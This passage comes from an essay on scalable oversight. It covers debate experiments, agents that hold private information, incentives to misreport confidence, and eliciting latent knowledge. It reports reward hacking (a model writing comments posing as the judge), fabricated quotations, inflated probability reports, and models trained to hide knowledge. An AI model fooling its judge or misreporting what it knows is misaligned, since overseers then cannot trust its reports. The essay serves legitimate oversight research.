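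Their other check is more convincing. They replaced the model's steps with tips for teaching writing, which did worse, even with mathematical terms swapped in. General advice on correcting students, from two American university websites, scored about as well overall as the model's steps and did well on caring, but it scored 0.40 to 0.60 points lower on usefulness. The model's steps therefore contained something specific to teaching maths, although the experts' stated steps seem to have contained nearly as much of it.

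All of these results depend on scores from a language model, GPT-4o. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. Their ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, where 1 would mean an identical order. Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave scores similar to GPT-4o's. Two newer Claude models largely reproduced the first test's results, but the steps written by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not help.

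The experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without guidance, and 0.68 points lower than its replies with steps drawn from those experts. The steps may have helped the model do consistently what the experts do at their best, since its scores varied less than theirs. Or GPT-4o may reward explicit politeness more than a child would benefit from it. No pupil read the replies, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

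### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on a harder kind of judgment in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals answering 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Working alone, four researchers scored each question's three proposals, then discussed them in pairs, revised their scores and reported their confidence.

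Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and reported strong confidence after the discussion. The model had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. To estimate how well a human expert would do, Baig and colleagues used the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. These scores matched the researcher's preference 77% of the time.

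The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others scored between 41% and 59%. With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, at least one would have reached 60% roughly half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning effort, which is some further evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

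Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

Part of the problem was that models paid too much attention to the research question. They saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said to judge a proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question. But in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 chose the expert's favourite only 31% of the time, compared with 47% when Baig and colleagues hid the question. Hiding it raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

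The models also gave little weight to a proposal's newness, a clue they could recognise. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them separately which proposal was newer, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. The models mostly preferred whichever proposal they rated as more important, and those ratings were a poor guide to the researchers' preferences.

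### How far the researchers agreed with each other

Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal just 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, as researchers who had taken part then agreed with those outside the discussion 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement further.

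The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases, and other reasonable ways of choosing the pairs would have given between 70% and 82%. A single researcher set the labels for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the test partly measures whether a model shares that person's taste.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Rereading the proposal could correct a misreading, but expectations about what will work come partly from years of running experiments, and a short proposal contains little of that experience.

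In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked over their judgments and the models had not. One of the team accepted that it might be fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Another reader thought neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models could not search the web.

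### Why one study succeeded and the other did not

The two studies measured success differently. Cho and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply was good, so several kinds of reply to the same child could score well. Baig and colleagues tested whether a model made the same choice as a particular expert. Their models might have looked much better if a language model had marked the choices on merit, and GPT-4o might have looked worse if Cho and colleagues had asked it to predict which of two replies a teacher would prefer. Because neither team ran the other's test, the results do not show that models can learn teaching skill but not research judgment.

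Noisy labels explain only a little of the gap between models and researchers. Suppose that every pair of proposals has a right answer, and that the researcher who set the label and the one who checked it each find that answer with probability p, independently. The chance that they agree is

p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 77% of the time, p is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time, just four points more. Baig and colleagues' own breakdown also suggests that the correction is small. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, Fable 5 still matched it only 64% of the time.

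The calculation assumes that a right answer exists and that the researchers' errors are unrelated. If they favour the same fashionable topics, they could agree often and still be wrong about which projects would succeed. *TASTE* measures agreement, not whether anyone carried out the research and learned something from it.

Judging research projects is also harder than correcting primary school maths. A maths mistake has a known correction, and teachers have long experience of how children react. The value of a research project may take years to emerge, and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found. Researchers therefore get less feedback to help them develop a reliable skill, and a model may have less to learn from their past choices.

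Baig and colleagues showed models how the researchers had judged other proposals, which is the closest parallel to the tutoring study. The models saw full proposals, scores and comments for 30 of the 45 questions. Adding these examples to the instructions raised Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from 59% to 66%. Fable 5 barely changed, and another Claude model, Opus 5, fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a reviewer liked. One model described a reviewer as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and then looked for features that this person had marked down before.

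Cho and colleagues first had the model turn hundreds of examples into general steps, while the models in *TASTE* predicted directly from the examples. A model that first wrote down what the researchers rewarded might have identified their preference for new ideas, as GPT-4o identified the teachers' encouragement.

More data might help too. The judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) learned from 700,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in a pair other researchers would cite more, and it outperformed leading general models such as GPT-5.2. But citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, and few banks or laboratories have 700,000 comparable decisions to learn from.

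### When agreement with experts is the wrong target

A test in which an overseer picks the better of two proposals cannot show whether it approves too many. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge machine-learning proposals one at a time and compared their answers with experts' judgments. Under a standard prompt, an open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, correctly identified every sound proposal but only 5% of the weak ones. A more critical prompt raised the share of weak proposals it identified to 56% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74%. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which agreement with experts does not measure.

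Agreement is an even worse target if the overseer is supposed to check those same experts. Suppose a bank trains an AI on a loan officer's past decisions until it can predict them almost perfectly. If he favours people from his home town, the AI will learn to favour them too and will approve loans it should question. It could still catch lapses, such as a rushed decision that does not fit his usual pattern. To find his regular mistakes, it would have to learn from how the loans turned out.

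### Skill in the record and facts outside it

GPT-4o could learn from the teachers because it saw both the pupils' mistakes and the teachers' replies. It could find the rule connecting them even if the teachers couldn't state it.

The hardware shop's file, by contrast, contains the officer's recommendation but not the eight years of conversations behind it. Suppose again that he recommends 40 of every 100 applicants with files like the shop owner's. An AI could learn that rate from thousands of his files, but it could not predict which applicants he would recommend, because the files don't record what distinguishes them.

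Let X be the record, U what only the officer knows, and D his decision, which depends on both. Past cases can teach an overseer how D usually varies with X, but in a new case its only clue to U is D itself. If the officer recommends an applicant whose accounts would normally lead him to refuse, he probably either knows something in her favour or has some other reason to want the loan approved, and the overseer can't tell which from the recommendation.

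Some of a loan officer's skill is in how he reads accounts, and a model could learn that part. Liu's models, which imitated Chinese loan officers, did something similar but did not capture what the officers learned from telephone calls. If a bank recorded officers' meetings with borrowers, a model would have more of the information that officers respond to. It might then learn which questions a good officer asks when cash flow suddenly drops, and detect when another officer fails to ask them.

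An overseer can get a missing fact only from someone who knows it or from a source outside the file. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an AI agent that gets missing facts by questioning employees. The agent started with only the name and column headings of a company's data table and had to find out what the columns meant. After each answer, it listed what was still missing and decided whether to ask the same person another question or ask someone else. It recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew everything at the start.

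An employee who knew what a column meant could explain it, so most of this knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, despite the paper's title. The employees were also simulated by language models, which were not trying to win loans. The simulations are therefore evidence that an agent can recover plain facts, such as the payment to the wholesaler, by questioning people who have no reason to slant their answers.

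## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

The simulated employees whom Zuin and colleagues' AI agent questioned had no reason to slant their answers. A loan officer who wants a loan approved does have a reason, and one remedy is to have someone with the opposite aim respond to him. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems this way and called the method debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and the system whose answer the judge picks earns a reward. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that debaters would learn to win by telling the truth.

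Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They often assign the consultant its answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. This imitates a bad case of everyday AI use, in which a person hears one confident adviser and cannot tell whether it is right. The hardware shop's officer is much like a consultant, because the overseer hears only from him.

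To measure whether a judge finds the truth, researchers need questions with known answers. They also need a judge who knows less than the debaters, just as an overseer would know less than the loan officer or very capable AI it oversees. A simple way to get both is to ask questions about a text that only the debaters can read.

### Stories the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge didn't help, and judges nearly always began close to 50-50. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge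 knew they were exact.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debates were shorter than the consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

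When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. As a consultant, it argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often than when it argued for the correct answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one.

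| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues later ran tournaments between sets of debating instructions (*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, 2025). In one small test, the instructions that won more often also led judges to more right answers.

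Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which hid an article from the judge. Debate generally beat consultancy, but this is a weak test because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. On the hidden-article tasks, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone, which is a harder test. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone. Judges did best on the hidden-article tasks when they were allowed to read the article.

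### What exact quotations contributed

In a debate about a story the judge cannot read, the debaters show the judge passages from it. If the judge already has all the facts, debaters can add only reasoning, which the judge must be able to follow. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case.

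Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations help judges. Their software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. AI judges became less accurate when debaters could argue without quoting. They were most accurate when debaters could only quote, because free argument helped the side with the wrong answer. The judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to. Kenton and colleagues think these results suggest that checking quotations contributed more to accuracy than the arguments did. They add that an overseer of highly capable AI may not have a quotation-checking tool.

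Quotations do not fully explain why judges made fewer mistakes with debaters than with consultants. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet judges made more mistakes with the consultants. They suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility if an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it.

Debate can also help when the judge sees everything, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a programming or logic problem and a copy of it criticised the answer for a weaker judge. This beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the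 judge, and the judge did much less checking after reading the criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise.

A judge that can see a program can test the critic's counterexample, but an overseer told that a shop owner seems honest has nothing to test. However careful it is, it cannot meet the condition that the judge can check the critic's claims.

### People and weaker AI judges when no text is hidden

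*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 507 human judges. They chose between true and false statements on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before and after Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The experiment did not hide a text from the judges. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

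The 507 people were split across five versions of the experiment. In the basic debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine ahead. But the percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and a nine-point gap between groups that small could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

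*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found similar results. People judged claims about COVID-19 debated by AIs that could cite sources. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, which they chose to be weaker than the debater. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and three other commercial models showed no clear change. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results provide little evidence about how the strongest current models would judge.

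The commercial models had probably learned most of the facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it gives the judge missing information than when the judge has to revise an existing belief. That would explain why their human judges improved even with no text hidden, since most people know little about these topics. It would also fit the hidden-story results, in which AI judges started near 50% and improved greatly.

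Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate. Voting did not reliably help AI judges.

### Training AI systems to win debates

In most of these experiments, researchers only instructed existing models to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts, which could also teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from such training.

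In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported a larger test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress. They were concerned with reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task.

Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap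 between training without debate and training on the right answers.

The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured long criticisms, and without one the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. The judge could have checked these against the solution, but it often believed them. Letting the other side reply made up for much of the weaker judge's disadvantage.

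Training went worse in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which used a variant of debate called a prover-estimator game. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

Mathematics also gives the judge something definite to check. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones. Their result is encouraging for tasks with checkable answers, but it has not been shown to extend to tasks such as choosing between the research proposals in *TASTE*, let alone judging a borrower's character.

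### From quotations to impressions

The case against relying on debate for soft information has four premises:

1. Debate worked in the hidden-story experiments largely because debaters could show the judge passages it could trust.
2. A verified quotation is hard information, because software can confirm it and the words are the same for every reader.
3. An officer's impression of a borrower gives him nothing comparable to show.
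4. Often only the officer was there, so no opponent can challenge his account from knowledge.

If these are true, success with hidden stories gives little reason to expect debate to work on the hardware shop's loan. Khan and colleagues accept much of this. They limit their findings to cases with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater "could simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct".

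The test without quotations supports the claim that much of debate's benefit came from quotations. Carro and colleagues' result is some evidence against it, because people's judgments improved although the debaters had no hidden text to quote. But those debates were about public facts that both debaters knew, and a judge could compare each story with common sense. Evidently, something other than quotations can limit how far the debater on the wrong side misleads the judge, but it is hard to see what would do so in a debate about the shop owner's honesty.

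Even when a debater quotes a story exactly, the judge needs an opposing debater who has read it, because the quotation is hard information but its meaning may not be. For example, a character who says he never left the ship may be lying, and only someone who has read the rest of the story can point that out.

The claim about impressions applies to only part of what the officer knows. The wholesaler's invoice or a recording of something the owner had said would work just like a verified quotation. But he has nothing to quote in support of his impression that she runs the business well.

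The lack of an informed opponent may be the most serious problem. Let f be the chance that an opponent convincingly refutes a false claim, and t the chance that it convincingly attacks a true one. If the opponent does not refute the claim, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × (1 − t)/(1 − f).

Suppose the judge starts at 50%. An opponent who has read the same story might challenge a false claim with probability f = 0.8 and a true one with probability t = 0.1. If the claim goes unchallenged, the odds that it is true become 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1, and the probability rises to 82%. An AI opponent that has only the shop's file cannot tell whether a claim about the owner's honesty is true, so f equals t and the probability stays at 50%. It can still attack the weak accounts, but the overseer could read those for itself.

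An opponent who had met the owner would help less than the one who had read the story, because he too would have no evidence to show the judge. If he could convincingly refute 30% of false claims and 20% of true ones, his failure to refute a claim would raise the probability that it was true to only 53%.

Debate has a further drawback for soft information when experimenters assign the sides. A debater told to defend an answer will call it correct whatever he knows, so his opinion is worthless as evidence. This matters little when the debate is about a hidden story, because the passages are still evidence, but it matters much more when the debate is about an officer's impression, because his sincere opinion is most of the evidence.

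### A second visit, cross-examination or a rival

A bank could create an informed opponent by sending another officer to the shop. Suppose that half of similar applicants are honest, and that each officer judges honesty correctly 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. If the first officer thinks the owner is honest and the second agrees, the probability that she is honest rises from 70% to 84%. The second officer should ideally report before hearing the first one's view. Making the officers argue assigned sides would lose this gain, because it comes from having two independent opinions.

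A second visit also can't replace the eight years the first officer spent getting to know the owner. She may be on her best behaviour for an hour, and the visitor can't observe the payment to the wholesaler because it has already happened. The visitor could find out whether she knows her margins, but would learn much less about how she acts when money is short.

Cross-examination takes less work. In some of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, careful questioning drew the evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An overseer could ask the officer when the owner paid the wholesaler, who else knew and which debts she left unpaid. Each answer might lead to a document or a person, and an officer who had made up the story would risk contradicting himself. But the officer could be sincere and still be wrong about her, in which case his answers would be consistent.

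The experimental evidence on questioning is also discouraging. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges did no better when they could question the debaters, and AI judges did slightly worse. Those judges could already see quotations, so questions might help more when judges have none. Kenton and colleagues listed debate with cross-examination as future work in 2024.

The bank could also hear from someone with independent knowledge and a different interest, such as a former employee, a supplier or another lender. A supplier might know that the owner paid him late every winter while paying the wholesaler promptly. He could challenge the officer's account with facts the officer never had, and perhaps with unpaid invoices. But he may want the bank to lend so that the owner can pay him, and a competing lender may prefer not to share what it knows.

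If neither side has documents, the overseer has to choose between two unsupported accounts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that the false one could easily persuade it. In the study, AI models were as persuasive when they argued for falsehoods as when they argued for truths, if the listener had little confidence to begin with. Falsehoods did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth. An overseer who has never met the person the decision concerns is more like the unsure listener.

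These remedies work mainly by making part of the officer's knowledge checkable or by adding an independent opinion. Both are useful, and a bank could do either without a debate.

### An experiment with evidence that debaters cannot quote

The argument against debate is an inference from experiments on other kinds of evidence, and researchers could test it. Volunteers could each borrow $50 and decide a month later whether to pay it back. Before that, each would talk for an hour with one or two debaters. The judge would see a short written record, hear the debate and predict whether the volunteer will repay. Researchers would vary two features of the experiment.

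| | Both debaters met the borrower | Only one debater met the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| **Debaters can play exact extracts from the meeting** | Closest to the hidden-story experiments | One informed side, with checkable evidence |
| **Debaters can only describe the meeting** | Closest to Khan and colleagues' test without quotations | Closest to the hardware shop |

Each debater would privately predict repayment before learning which side to argue. If these predictions were no more accurate than predictions from the written record, the debaters learned nothing useful from the meetings, and no form of debate could help the judge. If they were more accurate, the experimenters could compare three judges: one who reads only the record, one who also sees the private predictions, and one who reads the record and hears the debate. Debate would be worth the extra effort only if the third judge did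 better than the second.

Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 350 judgments in each group, by the formula used earlier for default rates. An improvement that large in the bottom right cell of the table would seriously weaken the argument against debate. If judges improved only when debaters could play extracts, recording meetings would help banks more than staging debates.

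The debaters should include people. An AI debater would have a transcript of the meeting, and the experimenters could forbid it to quote the transcript. This restriction would test how a judge handles claims it cannot verify, but not how it handles an impression that the debater cannot put into words.

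## When the AI being checked has seen what its overseer has not

An AI agent can have private information too. A warehouse robot has sensors that the staff cannot read, and a coding agent may have read a program that its manager has never opened. When such an agent proposes a plan, its overseer has to decide whether to trust it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this decision as a game.

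### The robot and the broken shelf bracket

In Tong's main example, a robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors detect whether a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator cannot see the bracket and knows nothing about robotics, but only she knows how much each outcome would matter to her.

| Result | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is broken | Chance if it is sound |
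|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal retrieval | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster retrieval, item slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| Retrieval 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |

On average, the plan is worth −840 if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. Stopping it is worth 0. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the plan at

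0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49.

She therefore trusts it. She would want to stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

Suppose the bracket is broken. The robot can go ahead or ask for a review, which lowers the payoff by 100. In this game, the operator can stop the plan only if the robot asks. If she treats a request as a formality, she will still think the plan is worth +49 and approve it. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 without stopping the plan, so the robot goes ahead and the stack probably falls.

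If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request raises her estimate from 30% to 100%. She stops the plan without needing to know what a shelf bracket is, and the loss is 100 instead of 840.

The robot must also consider that the operator might want the item despite that risk. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would stop the plan is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how common hazards are, because the robot asks only when it has found one.

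Requests lose value if the robot makes too many. If it also asked in half of the safe cases, a request would raise her estimate to only 46%. That is still enough for her to stop the plan, but she would also stop many safe retrievals. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are scarce and therefore informative.

An operator who ignores requests can learn from the results over repeated rounds. In this example she would learn quickly, because 90% of retrievals from the broken shelf end in a kind of accident that never happens with a sound shelf. But she learns only after the accident, so this doesn't help when the decision is made only once.

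### When the robot and the operator want different things

Tong assumes that the robot and the operator share one reward. Suppose a developer instead rewarded the robot for each completed retrieval. Asking could then only reduce its reward, so it would learn not to, much as Stein's managers keep quiet about bad projects. The operator could infer nothing from its silence and would again approve a plan she values at +49.

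A shared goal matters even more for the hardware shop's loan. In its request, the robot warns against its own plan, and an agent rewarded for completing plans has no reason to fake such a warning. The shop's overseer, however, is inclined to refuse the loan, and the private information favours the owner. An agent rewarded for getting loans approved would report good news about every applicant, so the overseer could not rely on its reports.

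### Paying for accurate confidence

An agent could give the overseer more detail by summarizing its private information as a probability, for example that the shop owner has a 70% chance of repaying. The overseer cannot see the basis for the number, but it can later compare the number with what happened.

A standard way to do this is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between the report and the outcome, counted as 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. If the agent's own estimate is p and it reports r, the average penalty is

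(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent cannot change the second term, so it does best to report r = p.

The trouble starts when the same report also decides whether the agent gets its way. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that maximizes

−β(r − p)² + γq(r).

Here β is the weight on accuracy, γ is what approval is worth to the agent, and q(r) is the probability that the overseer approves after a report of r. Take the simple rule q(r) = r, under which a report of 70% wins approval 70% of the time. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2β(r − p) + γ = 0, so the agent reports

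r = p + γ/(2β),

or 1 if that is higher than 1.

With γ/β = 0.09, every report below the 100% cap is 4.5 percentage points too high. An estimate of 70% becomes a report of 74.5%, and the overseer can recover the estimate by subtracting 4.5 points. The overseer cannot recover the estimate at the cap, because the agent reports 100% whether its estimate is 96% or 99%.

The correction also requires the overseer to know γ/β, which depends on how developers trained the agent. If agents have different ratios, no single correction works for all of them. Under scoring rules other than Brier's, the exaggeration can also vary with the estimate. The overseer could measure the exaggeration from past outcomes, but a small exaggeration, like a small gain from overrides, would take very many loans to detect.

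### Why the overseer's best rule makes reports dishonest

The rule q(r) = r keeps the exaggeration predictable but leads to poor decisions. Suppose a bank breaks even on borrowers with a 40% chance of repaying. (Real lenders need a much higher chance, but this is Lovén and Tarkoma's running example.) With γ/β = 0.09, an agent whose estimate is 30% would get approval 34.5% of the time, and one whose estimate is 80% would be refused 15.5% of the time. The bank would rather approve every loan with a chance of repayment above 40% and none below.

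Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can do this. The best rule has to respond sharply to the report somewhere in its range, which gives some agents a reason to exaggerate. In their set-up, only rules that ignore the report keep every report honest, and those rules cannot separate good loans from bad ones.

Their solution is to expect the exaggeration and raise the approval threshold. When γ/β is 0.09, an agent will exaggerate by up to √0.09, or 30 percentage points, to win approval. If the bank set the threshold at 40%, any agent with an estimate above 10% would claim at least 40%. If it sets the threshold at 70%, exaggerating is worthwhile only for agents with estimates of at least 40%, the ones the bank wants to approve. Agents with lower estimates report honestly and are refused.

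The bank then makes the right decisions, but every estimate between 40% and 70% is reported as 70%. That does no harm if the bank only has to say yes or no, but it is a serious problem if the bank also uses the number to set interest rates or put money aside for losses.

The right bar also depends on γ/β, which the bank has to estimate. If the ratio is really 0.16, agents will exaggerate by up to 40 points, and loans with a 30% chance of repayment will clear the bar. Above 0.36, no bar works, because some agents whose loans have less than a 40% chance of repayment will gain by falsely claiming certainty. The bank could then approve claims of certainty only some of the time, which makes lying less attractive but turns away good borrowers. Developers can reduce the problem by giving accuracy more weight in training.

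The model also leaves out the selective labels problem. To score low reports, a bank would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

### Questions that no outcome will settle

A bank eventually learns whether the shop owner repays, but it may never learn whether she is honest. In 2020 Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, called facts like her honesty inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if training a model on things they can check also leads it to report that information correctly. A model that predicts what a person will say next may have inferred what that person is thinking. Its developers can check the prediction against the person's words but have no way to check the inference.

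Developers could train the model to give plausible, consistent answers about her thoughts. But it might learn to give whatever answer its trainers find most convincing, and a capable model could keep a false story consistent. Christiano argued that people cannot do without such information, because a firm that managed only what it could measure would use up everything else, including its customers' goodwill.

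In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into the research problem of how to train a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences and predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera.

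The owner wants to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. One approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates what the system has worked out into words would do well in this training, but so would one that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe, and it would do equally well. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, training will favour the second reporter, because it copies the mistake.

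The second kind of reporter would be useless to a bank. Asked about the hardware shop's owner, it would predict what the overseer would conclude from the file and report that she is a poor risk. The overseer would only get back its own opinion, and might take it as confirmation.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected this training once they found one plausible way it could fail. They did not show that it would usually fail. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

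### Reading what a model knows from its internals

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They have no comparable access to a loan officer's thinking. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as the difference between true and false statements. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an early test by Mallen and co-authors, who trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes applied to the models' middle layers could often still find the correct answer.

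Probes can also detect some deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on a Llama model. The probe caught about 87% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test, at a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers. But the researchers knew which answers were deceptive, so they could tell whether the probe worked. A bank has no list of which borrowers are honest. If it trained a probe on easy cases, it could not be sure that the probe was still accurate in hard ones, as with the vault's reporter.

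Simpler methods sometimes work better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers got models to reveal their secrets most effectively by writing the first words of an answer and letting the model continue, without looking inside the model.

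A test published in August 2026 was more discouraging about reading a model's internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator the transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a certain change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve the investigator's predictions, although such tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the link existed.

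The main tests used two fairly small open models and examined the causes of behaviour rather than facts a model knows about the world. They do not rule out a good probe for one particular fact, but they suggest that a bank could not yet rely on these tools to find out why an agent recommended a loan.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought. An overseer could read it as it would read an officer's notes, but only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the decision. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes one way to test this. Researchers change a fact that was decisive according to the reasoning and see whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies.

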